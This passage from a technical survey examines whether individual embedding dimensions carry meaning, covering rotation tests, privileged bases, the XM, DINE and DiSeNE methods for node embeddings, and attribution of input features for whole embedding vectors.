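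They then computed a saliency map for every dimension, which scores each pixel's importance to that dimension's value. If each dimension responds to its own part of the image, the maps of different dimensions should correlate weakly, and the correlation should fall as β rises. On MNIST it fell only slightly, with a rank correlation of −0.15 between β and the similarity of the maps. On dSprites it rose, with a rank correlation of +0.43. The dSprites model with the least similar maps was a TC-VAE at β = 1, the weakest setting. Even that model was hard to interpret, because one of its dimensions responded to the inside of a square in one image and only to the square's edges in a similar image.

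Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that different factors need not occupy different pixels. A shape's position and scale both show in its edges, so two dimensions that separate these factors perfectly may still have similar saliency maps. This is convincing, and it means the experiment is good evidence against identifying a dimension from its saliency map but much weaker evidence that the dimensions have no meaning. The experiment also did not measure how closely each dimension followed a factor.

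Another measurement, of how evenly each pixel's importance was spread over the dimensions, partly supports disentanglement. The spread narrowed as β rose, with rank correlations of −0.56 on MNIST and −0.76 on dSprites, so fewer dimensions responded strongly to the same pixel. But it stayed close to its maximum, so a typical pixel still mattered to several dimensions.

The problem is likely to be at least as bad in graphs. A node's degree and its clustering coefficient both depend on the edges around it, so a method such as TAGE could highlight the same edges for a dimension that encodes degree and for one that encodes clustering.

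### What can make an axis special

The rotation argument fails when some part of the model or its training treats each coordinate separately. The most common case is a nonlinearity that acts on one number at a time, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. On the original axes, ReLU turns L, R, L1 and R1 into (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are all different. On the rotated axes, R and R1 both become (0, 0), so every later layer receives the same input for both.

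Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether retraining could repair the damage caused by rotating a layer. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated its first layer before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same with each following layer. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. In a network without nonlinearities, the next layer could have undone each rotation exactly.

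There is also direct evidence that embeddings align with the usual axes because the nonlinearity is applied along them. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small image autoencoders that apply the nonlinearity along other directions. The embeddings clustered around the new directions and showed no alignment with the usual ones. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give a theoretical reason in *Contravariance Theory*. A ReLU unit's output bends where its input crosses zero, and a linear map between two networks cannot remove the bend. They prove that if two networks match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, the units whose bends matter to the task must match one to one. The exact theorem requires a perfect linear match, but they also give an approximate version.

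A sparsity penalty on the sum of absolute values favours vectors that lie along an axis. For example, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.41. Requiring values to be non-negative rules out many rotations, such as one that takes (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71). *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* argues that contrastive encoders need some constraint of this kind to break the symmetry between rotated versions of an embedding. In SimCLR, an ordinary contrastive encoder, almost every value was non-zero, and images as different as planes and dogs could have similar values in a given dimension. Neither constraint fixes the order of the axes, so dimension 3 in one run may be dimension 8 in the next. Non-negativity also still allows small rotations if all the vectors are well above zero in every dimension.

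A dimension can also get its meaning from the input. After one round of averaging on the ten papers, the first number was the share of "gene" in a paper's neighbourhood, because averaging kept each word in its own dimension. A trained GNN also multiplies by a learned matrix W, which can mix the words, so its dimensions may not keep their original meanings.

The least obvious influence is the training algorithm. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. They expected its axes to be arbitrary because layers read from and write to it only through learned matrices. Instead, they found that a few dimensions had extremely large values. They measured this by kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with more extreme values. Kurtosis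 was far above 3 on the original axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same small language model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which does not depend on the choice of axes. With Adam, the kurtosis exceeded that of a normal distribution by more than 100, while the excess stayed at about 0 with stochastic gradient descent. Adam's dependence on the axes also affects how well it trains transformers. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that it does worse after random rotations of the parameters.

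Looking at the loss is therefore not enough. For instance, a GraphSAGE layer ends with a nonlinearity, so the encoder may be unable to produce a rotated version of its own output. Training with Adam could favour some axes even without that nonlinearity. But extreme values only show that an axis is unusual, not that it stands for anything a person would recognise.

### Do trained axes match concepts better than random ones?

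Early evidence suggested that single dimensions do not have a meaning of their own. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that gave the highest value for a single unit of an image classifier, then did the same for random directions. Both sets looked coherent, with features such as digits that shared a stroke. They concluded that the space as a whole holds the meaning, and noted that word vectors are stable only up to a rotation.

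This test relied on visual inspection, which is a weak basis for a comparison. If a network gives similar images similar vectors, the top images along almost any direction will probably have something in common. The result shows that random directions can look meaningful, but leaves open whether single units are better.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues used images labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, and counted a unit as a detector if the area where it was most active overlapped sufficiently with the labelled area of some concept. They then applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise places. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, although it held the same information. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop in a second network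 as well.

This is strong evidence that the axes of these layers were special. However, the rotated layer still had a fifth as many detectors as the original, so finding a few dimensions that match concepts does not show that the axes mean anything. The threshold for a match was also lenient, requiring an overlap of only 4% of the combined area.

The newest evidence is more mixed. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused claims: that the same axes recur in independently trained models, and that an axis corresponds to a known concept. Neither implies the other. For example, ordering axes by variance can make them repeatable without making them meaningful.

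They tested both claims in the residual streams of 12 language models. To compare two models, they paired each unit of one with the most correlated axis of the other and measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it was higher on the original axes for all 12 pairs. For linguistic features, the average advantage of the original axes ranged from 0.018 for grammatical correctness to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word relates to the senses. In one set of models followed through training, the advantage started near zero and grew, so most of it was learned.

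The best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find did better than the original axes for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin. They therefore call the original axes "partially canonical". The original axes' advantage over random axes is consistent but too small to justify labelling every dimension of such a model.

The evidence that single dimensions have meanings of their own looks stronger in vision and hearing models. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found axes that were consistent across networks and between networks and brains. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers either towards or away from the axes of a reference network, and those trained towards them were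 more accurate.

Agreement between the units of separately trained networks remains far from complete. Brown and colleagues found that the units of two trained networks usually matched less well than those of two untrained ones. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, found above-chance agreement between networks' axes, but they compared trained networks' axes with rotated versions of the same axes, not with untrained networks. Both findings can hold, because trained axes can agree better than their own rotations and still agree poorly.

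These results all come from models of images, sound and language. For node embeddings trained on dot products, it is safer to assume that the axes are arbitrary until a test shows otherwise.

### Running the test on an embedding

The test is to repeat the dimension analysis after a random rotation. It needs only the embeddings and some known factors, such as degree, community or the presence of a word.

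1. Score the original axes. On half the items, find the dimension most correlated with the factor. On the other half, square that dimension's correlation with the factor. Using separate halves prevents a lucky match from counting as a success.
2. Predict the factor from all dimensions together, again fitting on one half and scoring on the other. This shows whether the embedding holds the factor in a form that a linear model can read.
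3. Draw a random rotation. Bau and colleagues filled a square table with independent normal numbers and used the Gram–Schmidt procedure to turn its columns into perpendicular vectors of length 1. Multiply every embedding by this matrix, and check that distances between items have not changed.
4. Repeat the first step on the rotated embeddings, including the search for the best dimension. Do this for 99 different rotations. If the original axes were arbitrary, they would beat all 99 only about once in a hundred times.
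5. Compare the scores.

| Original axes compared with rotated axes | All dimensions together | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | Good prediction | The original axes favour this factor, so the matching dimension is worth explaining |
| About the same | Good prediction | The embedding holds the factor, but no axis is special for it |
| About the same | Poor prediction | A linear model finds little of the factor in the embedding |

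The rotated scores matter because the score expected by chance depends heavily on the number of dimensions. If two uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance hold a factor completely, the better one explains 82% of the factor's variance on average after a random rotation, and never less than 50%. With 64 such dimensions, the best one explains about 10% on average. A score of 0.6 would therefore be unremarkable with two dimensions but striking with 64.

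The size of the advantage matters as well as its consistency. With enough items, a dimension can outperform every rotation by a margin as small as those in the language models, which may be too small to support a useful label. A dimension that passes the test for one factor may also encode others, so it is worth correlating it with the other factors on the list before naming it.

Rescaling each dimension separately before the rotation can distort the comparison because it changes the distances between items, so it makes sense only if the application also rescales them. A few very long vectors can also dominate the correlations, so de Varda and colleagues left out certain tokens that they found inflated the results.

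The same approach works for analyses other than correlation. For example, if people write the labels, researchers can give them a mix of original and rotated dimensions without saying which is which. If people label the rotated dimensions just as confidently, and those labels predict new items just as well, the labels are not evidence that the original axes are more meaningful than the rotated ones.

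## Explaining dimensions one by one, and when this is justified

Explaining single dimensions makes sense if the axes have passed the rotation test or were trained to be readable. Some methods leave the embedding unchanged and match each dimension to something familiar, such as a group of nodes, a graph feature or a set of edges. Others replace the embedding with one whose dimensions are easier to read. An explanation of the replacement holds for the original only as far as the two agree, so it matters which one people use.

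*On the Interpretability and Evaluation of Graph Representation Learning* (Gogoglou, Bruss and Hines, 2019) includes an early attempt to score how interpretable a dimension is. *Explaining Node Embeddings* (Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) introduces XM ("eXplain eMbedding"), which relates dimensions to graph features such as degree. *DINE* (Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues, 2023) gives each dimension a set of edges, then rewrites the embedding to make those sets easier to understand. *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning* (Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla, 2025) presents DiSeNE, which trains a readable embedding from scratch.

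| Method | Embedding it explains | Cost | What its explanations can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gogoglou and colleagues' score | Original | A quick calculation | Membership of any groups the user supplies |
| XM's Explain matrix | Original | A quick calculation | Structure, or proximity and attributes if the user supplies such features |
| XM's training penalties | Replacement | Retraining the encoder | The same as the matrix |
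| DINE's edge scores | Original | A quick calculation | Proximity |
| DINE's retrofit | Replacement, built from the original vectors | Training a small autoencoder | Proximity |
| DiSeNE | Replacement, trained from scratch | Giving up the old embedding | Proximity |

### Matching a dimension to groups of nodes

Gogoglou and colleagues start from a known group C, such as a community or a category of users. They take the k nodes with the highest values in dimension d, where k is the size of the group, and compute the share of the group among them:

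$$IS(d,C)=\frac{|C\cap \text{top}_k(d)|}{|C|}\times 100$$

They do the same for the k lowest values. If the five highest papers on some dimension are L, L1, L2, L3 and R4, the left community scores 80.

BlogCatalog is a network of 10,312 bloggers in 39 categories. In a 128-dimensional random-walk embedding of it, dimension 0 corresponded mostly to categories 1 and 15, and dimension 120 to categories 1, 3 and 14. Each of these dimensions matched several categories, and category 1 matched both, as we would expect if the axes were arbitrary.

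Gogoglou and colleagues also found that the largest groups scored highly on many dimensions, which they attributed to the greater variety of patterns in large groups. But large groups also score higher by chance. With a random ordering, a group that makes up 5% of the nodes scores 5 on average, and one that makes up half of them scores 50. Taking the better of the two ends raises these averages. In the ten-paper graph, the left community can never score below 60, because one end always holds at least three of its five papers. The scores are therefore hard to interpret without comparing them with those from random orderings or rotated axes.

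### Matching a dimension to graph features

XM describes dimensions in terms that people already use for graphs. Shafi and colleagues listed 15 features, including PageRank and other centrality measures, and removed some that were highly correlated with others. The seven they kept were degree, clustering coefficient, the neighbours' average degree and average clustering, the spread of a node's personalized PageRank values, eccentricity (the distance to the farthest node) and Katz centrality (a measure of influence that counts walks through the graph). Users can replace these with their own list, which can include attributes.

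Each feature runs from 0 to 1. For a node with embedding y and feature vector f, the Explain matrix is

$$E=\frac{y\,f^\top}{\|y\|\,\|f\|}$$

The matrix has one row per dimension and one column per feature. Each entry is one embedding value times one feature value, divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Shafi and colleagues then scale the matrix to run from 0 to 1 and interpret each entry as how much that feature defines that dimension.

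The formula does not support this reading. Suppose a hub has the embedding (0.2, 0.8), with a degree of 0.9 and a clustering coefficient of 0.3. Before the division by length, the matrix is

| | Degree | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Dimension 2 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

Degree is three times as large as clustering in both rows because it is three times as large in f. Every row is a multiple of the same feature vector, so the matrix cannot show that dimension 1 follows degree while dimension 2 follows clustering. Finding that out requires comparing a dimension with a feature across many nodes, as the correlations in the rotation test do, but the Explain matrix uses only one node.

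This affects the case study on PubMed, in which Shafi and colleagues used the papers' 500 word features. They averaged each column of a paper's matrix, took the 25 highest features, and found that many of them were also among GNNExplainer's top 25. But a column's average is the feature's value times the average of the embedding's numbers. If that average is positive, the list is the paper's 25 largest word values, and any other embedding with a positive average would give the same list. Similarly, a row's average depends only on the size of the node's value in that dimension. Dimensions 14, 27 and 28 stand out for papers on type 2 diabetes because those papers have large values there, which is useful to know but doesn't require a feature list.

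### Matching a dimension to edges

TAGE can find the edges that influence one dimension, but it needs a trained edge scorer. DINE asks which edges a dimension helps to predict, and it can answer from the embedding alone. In embeddings such as those of DeepWalk, a large dot product between two nodes indicates that an edge between them is likely. DINE therefore takes the average product over all D dimensions and subtracts the average without dimension d:

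$$\mu_d(u,v)=\frac1D\sum_{q}u_qv_q-\frac1{D-1}\sum_{q\neq d}u_qv_q=\frac{u_dv_d-m}{D-1}$$

Here m is the average of the D products for that edge. The right-hand form shows that the score is positive exactly when the dimension's product is greater than m. The edges with positive scores form the dimension's subgraph.

A fuller calculation would use the Shapley value, which averages a dimension's contribution over every subset of the others. The number of subsets doubles with each added dimension, whereas DINE's score needs only one calculation per edge and dimension. Piaggesi and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation gets worse when dimensions depend strongly on each other.

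The subgraphs also depend on the axes. In the rotation example, the four papers start with one axis for degree and one for community. For the edge between L and L1, the products are −1 on the degree axis and 1 on the community axis, so the edge belongs to the community dimension, as one would hope. After the 45-degree rotation, both products are 0, so the edge belongs to neither dimension.

DeepWalk's dimensions did not do well by this method. Piaggesi and colleagues took a graph of 80 nodes, divided into eight cliques (groups in which every node links to every other), and used DeepWalk to embed it in eight dimensions. Most of the dimensions did not match a single clique, so they changed the embedding.

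### XM: penalties during training

XM can also change the embedding. Shafi and colleagues wanted Explain matrices with few large entries, in which different dimensions have different features. They measured this by the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This norm is a common substitute for the rank (the number of row-times-column patterns needed to build the matrix) because the rank is hard to minimise.

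For more control, XM does not minimise the norm directly. It adds two penalties to the encoder's usual loss, one on the absolute values in each column (sparsity) and one on the products between rows (orthogonality). With the formula for E, before any scaling to the range 0 to 1, these penalties simplify to

$$L_{\text{sparse}}=\frac{\|y\|_1}{\|y\|}\cdot\frac{\|f\|_1}{\|f\|},\qquad L_{\text{ortho}}(i,j)=\frac{|y_i\,y_j|}{\|y\|^2}$$

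where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The features have disappeared from the orthogonality penalty. In the sparsity penalty they contribute only a fixed factor for each node. Both penalties push a node to use few dimensions, but neither gives the encoder a reason to connect a particular dimension with degree.

The measured norms did fall. Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad (2024) give averages for four encoders on six networks in *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings*, the preprint of the XM paper. On an email network of 986 people, the norm fell from 8.1 to 1.6 for SDNE, an autoencoder, and from 16.1 to 7.6 for LINE, which learns from pairs of nearby nodes. Shafi and colleagues conclude that building SDNE's matrix takes about two simple patterns instead of eight.

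That conclusion does not follow. A matrix of the form yfᵀ contains a single pattern whatever the embedding, and shifting and rescaling all its entries together can add only one more. The reported values are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Dividing by the two lengths makes the nuclear norm exactly 1, and scaling each matrix to run from 0 to 1 makes it at least 1, yet the averages for DGI, a GNN trained without labels, were as low as 0.3. The matrices must have been scaled in some other way. If the division by length was left out, for example, the norm would fall whenever the embeddings became shorter.

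Shafi and colleagues also argue that XM reduces a lower bound on the divergence between its explanation and an ideal one. This is weak support, because a lower bound can fall while the divergence stays large.

The penalties had little effect on link prediction performance. On average, AUC, the probability that a model ranks a real edge above a pair of unlinked nodes, stayed within 2% of the original encoders', and training times were similar. Users can weaken the penalties to gain some accuracy, but the norm then falls less. However, the predictions came from a small neural network trained on top of the embeddings. This network could compensate for many changes in the vectors, so the result does not show that nodes kept their neighbours.

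### DINE: rewriting a finished embedding

DINE's retrofit needs only the trained vectors. A one-layer autoencoder encodes each vector as K numbers between 0 and 1, which replace the original embedding.

Two further losses make the dimensions readable. The orthogonality loss discourages overlap between the dimensions' subgraphs. For speed, it replaces the score μ with the product of two nodes' values, divided by K. This is reasonable if only a few dimensions are active on each edge, since the average m is then small. For each dimension, adding up the products for each node gives a list proportional to the nodes' values in that dimension. The loss pushes the dot products between these lists towards zero. Since no value is negative, two lists have a dot product of zero only if no node has a positive value in both dimensions. The size loss keeps the subgraphs similar in size, so that the edges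 don't all end up in one dimension's subgraph.

These losses and the non-negative values remove much of the freedom to rotate the axes, so DINE gives single dimensions a special status that DeepWalk's training does not.

To test the result, Piaggesi and colleagues found communities with the Louvain method, a standard algorithm for dividing a graph into densely connected groups. They then used the F1 score to measure how well each dimension's edges matched its closest community. The table compares DINE with SPINE, an earlier method that rewrites word embeddings as sparse vectors. The results in all three columns start from DeepWalk embeddings.

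| Graph | Match: DeepWalk | Match: SPINE | Match: DINE | AUC: DeepWalk | AUC: SPINE | AUC: DINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 0.491 | 0.543 | 0.641 | 0.949 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| PubMed | 0.457 | 0.608 | 0.605 | 0.965 | 0.902 | 0.933 |
| Blog | 0.483 | 0.632 | 0.590 | 0.758 | 0.673 | 0.747 |
| Flickr | 0.469 | 0.703 | 0.657 | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.759 |
| Wiki | 0.496 | 0.611 | 0.652 | 0.848 | 0.816 | 0.905 |

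DINE improves the match on all five graphs. SPINE does better than DINE on three of them but loses more accuracy in link prediction. DINE's subgraphs are also smaller than DeepWalk's. On CiteSeer, which has 3,668 edges here, a typical dimension's subgraph has about 180 edges with DINE and about 490 with DeepWalk, based on the reported sparsity scores.

The match scores are somewhat inflated for all three methods, because they include only the best dimensions that together cover 90% of the edges, at the best of several embedding sizes. They also measure only how well dimensions match communities, so a dimension that collected the edges around hubs in many different places would score poorly, even if someone studying the network found it easy to understand.

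The AUC columns show that DINE does more than choose better axes. Here the link predictions came directly from the dot products, which a rotation cannot change. Yet AUC on Flickr rose from 0.667, DeepWalk's best result at any size tested, to 0.759. Some pairs of nodes must therefore have become more or less similar relative to others. This helps link prediction, but an explanation of a node's position in the DINE embedding may not be true of its position in DeepWalk's.

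### DiSeNE: readable dimensions from the start

DiSeNE trains a new encoder, which can be a simple fully connected layer or a graph convolution. Its values are non-negative, and its loss has three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{rw}}+\sum_{d,l}\big[\cos(F_d,F_l)-\delta_{dl}\big]+\lambda\Big(1-\frac{H}{\log K}\Big)$$

The first part, L_rw, is a random-walk loss like node2vec's. In the second part, F_d lists how strongly each node belongs to dimension d's subgraph, and δ is 1 when d = l and 0 otherwise. This part penalises dimensions that share nodes, much as DINE's orthogonality loss does. In the third part, H is the entropy of the dimensions' total values and is highest when all K totals are equal. This part prevents the encoder from leaving dimensions empty.

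With perfect separation, each node would have a positive value in just one dimension, so the embedding would encode only the node's group. The random-walk loss works against this because a node such as L4, with neighbours in both communities, has to resemble both.

DiSeNE also ties edges to dimensions differently from DINE. It compares the product for an edge with the average for the same dimension over all edges:

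$$\phi_d(u,v)=h_d(u)h_d(v)-\frac1{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{(u',v')\in \mathcal E}h_d(u')h_d(v')$$

Here h_d(u) is node u's value in dimension d, and 𝓔 is the set of edges. DINE compares dimensions on one edge, and DiSeNE compares edges on one dimension. The two rules can give the same dimension completely different subgraphs, as in this example with two dimensions and three edges:

| Edge | Product in dimension 1 | Product in dimension 2 | DINE's assignment | DiSeNE's assignment |
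|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | neither |

DINE explains dimension 2 by edge C, to which both dimensions contribute little. DiSeNE explains it by edge B, where that dimension's product is highest. DiSeNE's rule seems better for learning what a dimension stands for, while DINE's is better for finding which dimension accounts for a given edge.

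In the DiSeNE preprint, Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla (2024) compared different methods' 128-dimensional embeddings of networks of citations (Cora), web pages (Wiki), Facebook friendships and protein interactions. They used DiSeNE's rule to find the subgraphs for every method and again compared these with communities.

| Graph | DeepWalk | DeepWalk with DINE | Graph autoencoder with DINE | DiSeNE with graph convolution |
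|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.363 | 0.511 | 0.569 | 0.834 |
| Wiki | 0.356 | 0.496 | 0.591 | 0.762 |
| Facebook | 0.602 | 0.813 | 0.843 | 0.967 |
| Proteins | 0.281 | 0.569 | 0.484 | 0.515 |

DiSeNE leads by a wide margin except on proteins, where DeepWalk with DINE does best. These scores are not comparable with those in the DINE paper, where DeepWalk with DINE scored 0.652 on Wiki. Its score here is 0.496, which is lower partly because this average includes all 128 dimensions.

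Piaggesi and colleagues also tested whether a node's value in a dimension reflects how close the node is to that dimension's subgraph. On Cora, the correlation between value and closeness was 5.3 times as high for a dimension's own subgraph as for randomly matched ones. The ratio was 2.3 for the graph autoencoder with DINE and 1.1 for DeepWalk. This supports the interpretation in *Disentangled & Self-Explainable Node Embeddings (DiSeNE)*, a short web summary, that a high value means the node is close to the dimension's subgraph. But these ratios don't show how strong the correlations were.

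The most informative test used artificial graphs in which the right answer was known. The researchers attached 32 cliques of ten nodes to a random graph, trained a classifier to recognise clique members, and found the dimensions each prediction relied on. They checked whether those dimensions pointed to the node's own clique. On one of these graphs, DiSeNE scored 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.35 for the better DINE version and 0.15 for DeepWalk. DiSeNE's dimensions can therefore help explain a prediction as well as an embedding, at least in a graph made of clear communities.

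Separating the dimensions sacrifices little accuracy. The fairest comparison is with a graph autoencoder that has a similar encoder and random-walk loss but doesn't separate dimensions. In link prediction, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, DiSeNE scored 0.885 against the autoencoder's 0.911 on Cora and was within 0.003 of it on the other three graphs. In node classification on four biological networks, DiSeNE was slightly ahead on two and behind by 0.011 and 0.021 on the others. The larger drawback is that every system using the old embedding has to switch to the new one, and task models need retraining.

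Piaggesi and colleagues leave attributes out of DiSeNE because attributes may not match the connections. They suggest giving attributes to a task model as separate inputs alongside the embedding. They also acknowledge that hubs, bridges and peripheral nodes may explain some social networks better than communities do.

### From dimensions to positions

In the XM preprint, Shafi and colleagues make the larger claim that explaining the dimensions also explains each node's position as a by-product. Their evidence is a karate club's friendship network, which they embedded in 16 dimensions with DGI. The club's instructor and president were close together in a two-dimensional plot of the embedding. The Explain matrices for these two nodes also looked alike, with high values for degree and Katz centrality, while a student's matrix looked different.

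A short calculation shows why this is not an explanation. Multiplying the matrices of nodes a and b entry by entry, before any scaling to the range 0 to 1, and adding up the results gives their similarity:

$$\langle E_a,E_b\rangle=\cos(y_a,y_b)\cdot\cos(f_a,f_b)$$

The first factor is the closeness that needs explaining, and the second is the similarity of whichever features the user chose. Nothing connects the two, so two nearby nodes with similar features will have similar matrices even if those features played no part in the embedding.

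The published paper contains evidence of this. When Shafi and colleagues kept the encoder and the number of dimensions but replaced the structural features with the number of steps to four chosen members, the instructor's matrix looked more like the student's than the president's. In an appendix, they note that most encoders place a hub close to a low-degree node if an edge joins them, even though their features differ. L and L1 are such a pair, and a matrix that highlights L's high degree doesn't explain why L1 is nearby. Rotating the embedding would also change the Explain matrix without changing the nodes' relative positions. As defined, the matrix describes a node's own numbers and features but doesn't explain its position.

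Dimensions can explain closeness if each has a reliable meaning and the measure of closeness splits into one part per dimension. DiSeNE comes nearest to meeting both conditions. Suppose its two dimensions stand for the left and right communities, and the embeddings are (0.9, 0) for L, (0.7, 0.3) for L4, (0.3, 0.7) for R4 and (0, 0.9) for R.

| Pair | From the left community | From the right community | Dot product |
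|---|---|---|---|
| L and L4 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| L4 and R4 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| L and R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L and L4 are similar because both belong to the left community, and L4 and R4 are similar because each belongs partly to both communities. This explains their similarity and is easy to read. But it covers only communities, so it can't express that L and R are both hubs, or that L1 and R4 share a word.

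Most embeddings in use do not have such dimensions. Hajiramezanali et al. write that the individual numbers unsupervised GNNs produce lack clear, separate meanings. Papanikou and Pitoura object that explaining dimensions one at a time does not explain the representation's overall structure. This objection rules out the approach for an embedding whose axes fail the rotation test.

DINE may help explain an embedding already in use, because its decoder rebuilds each original vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per readable dimension, plus a constant. Someone could describe the original vector through those directions if the rebuilt vectors have nearly the same neighbours as the originals. Piaggesi and colleagues judged the new embedding by its subgraphs, link predictions and training time, so anyone using DINE this way would first need to compare the neighbours of the rebuilt and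 original vectors.

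## Crediting input features for the whole vector

When an embedding's dimensions have no reliable meaning, an explanation can still credit input features, such as pixels, words or edges, for the vector as a whole. Most methods for crediting inputs were designed for models that output a single number, such as the probability of a class. An embedding contains many numbers, so using these methods requires first reducing it to one number without favouring any dimension.

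### One number for the whole vector

Crabbé and van der Schaar use the dot product between the original embedding of x and the embedding of a changed input x′:

$$g_x(x')=\langle f(x),f(x')\rangle=\sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(x')$$

f(x) stays fixed while x′ varies. If both varied together, the formula would give the squared length of f(x′), which ignores direction. For example, moving an embedding from (1, 3) to (3, 1) leaves its length the same but lowers its dot product with the original from 10 to 6.

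An attribution method can then score each feature of x by its effect on g. The method has to be linear, as most common methods are, meaning that its scores for a sum of functions are the sums of its scores for each function. Each feature's score for g is then the sum of its scores for the single dimensions, each multiplied by the item's value in that dimension, but the method runs only once.

Integrated gradients is one such method. It starts from a baseline input x̄, which stands for missing information, and moves in a straight line to x. Each feature's score is its average gradient along the line multiplied by how far the feature moved:

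$$b_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_x}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x+\tau(x-\bar x)\big)\,d\tau$$

By the chain rule, these scores add up to the total change in g along the line. This property is called completeness, and here it gives

$$\sum_i b_i=g_x(x)-g_x(\bar x)=\|f(x)\|^2-\langle f(x),f(\bar x)\rangle$$

The scores therefore add up to the squared length of the embedding minus a constant that depends on the baseline. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove the same for any linear method that satisfies completeness. For SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, the constant is the average of g over the data.

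Suppose the encoder is f(x) = Wx, with

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the baseline is (0, 0). The item x = (1, 2) has the embedding (1, 3), so g(x′) = x′₁ + 3(x′₁ + x′₂) = 4x′₁ + 3x′₂. Multiplying by the feature values gives scores of 4 and 6, which add up to 10, the squared length of (1, 3).

| | First feature | Second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for dimension 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
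| Scores for dimension 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Whole vector (1 × dimension 1 + 3 × dimension 2) | 4 | 6 | 10 |

If we rotate all embeddings by a quarter turn, (1, 3) becomes (−3, 1). The scores for dimension 1 become −1 and −2, and those for dimension 2 become 1 and 0. The weighted sums are still 4 and 6. This holds for any rotation because rotations preserve dot products, so g remains the same function. The scores for the whole vector therefore don't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes.

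### The choice of origin

Shifting all embeddings by the same amount also preserves the distances between them, but it can change the scores. If we add (0, −3) to every embedding in the example, x moves to (1, 0). The function becomes g(x′) = x′₁, and the scores become 1 and 0. The second feature loses all its credit, even though every item still has the same nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance.

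The new scores also rank the features in the wrong order. Setting the second feature to zero moves the embedding by 2, while setting the first to zero moves it by only 1.41. Both distances are the same before and after the shift.

Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that the scores stay the same when the embedding space is rotated or reflected, but their proof doesn't cover shifts, which move the origin. Whether this matters depends on how the application measures closeness. Moving the origin changes dot products and cosine similarities, so explanations of a search that uses them need to account for the origin. Euclidean distances don't depend on the origin, so subtracting the average embedding from every vector before a distance-based search doesn't affect the results, but it can change the explanations.

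A simple remedy is to measure the embedding from the baseline's embedding, by replacing f(x) in g with f(x) − f(x̄). With integrated gradients, the scores then add up to

$$\langle f(x)-f(\bar x),\,f(x)\rangle-\langle f(x)-f(\bar x),\,f(\bar x)\rangle=\|f(x)-f(\bar x)\|^2$$

This is the squared distance between the item and the baseline, which doesn't change when the origin moves. In the example, the scores are 4 and 6 wherever the origin is.

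The scores still depend on the baseline input. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, so a baseline of (1, 0) would change the original scores from 4 and 6 to 0 and 6. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a black image as the baseline for images of digits, so black pixels get no credit, even where a gap in the stroke distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

### Do high-scoring features change the embedding?

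Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the scores on three encoders trained without labels:

- an autoencoder trained to remove noise from MNIST digits, with four dimensions;
- an autoencoder for ECG5000, a set of 5,000 heartbeats with 140 time steps each, with 64 dimensions;
- SimCLR, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 512 dimensions.

They replaced the highest-scoring features with baseline values and measured how far the embedding moved. The baselines were a black image for MNIST, the average normal heartbeat for ECG5000 and a blurred copy of the photograph for CIFAR-10. The heartbeat encoder was trained only on normal heartbeats and the test used abnormal ones, so the moments that scored highest were those when a heartbeat departed from normal.

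The embeddings moved sharply after the first few replacements and then more slowly. They moved significantly further than when the researchers replaced random features. Integrated gradients did best on all three encoders.

These results show that the scores identify features that affect the vector, but not that those features explain the item's neighbours. An embedding can move a long way and keep the same neighbours if no other items are nearby. The test also used the same baselines as the scores, so it can't show whether another baseline would have been more appropriate.

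A stricter test on MNIST removed the highest-scoring pixels from the dataset and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The loss rose more than it did when random pixels were removed, so the new autoencoder could not fully make up for the missing pixels by learning from the others.

### Explaining an embedding by similar training items

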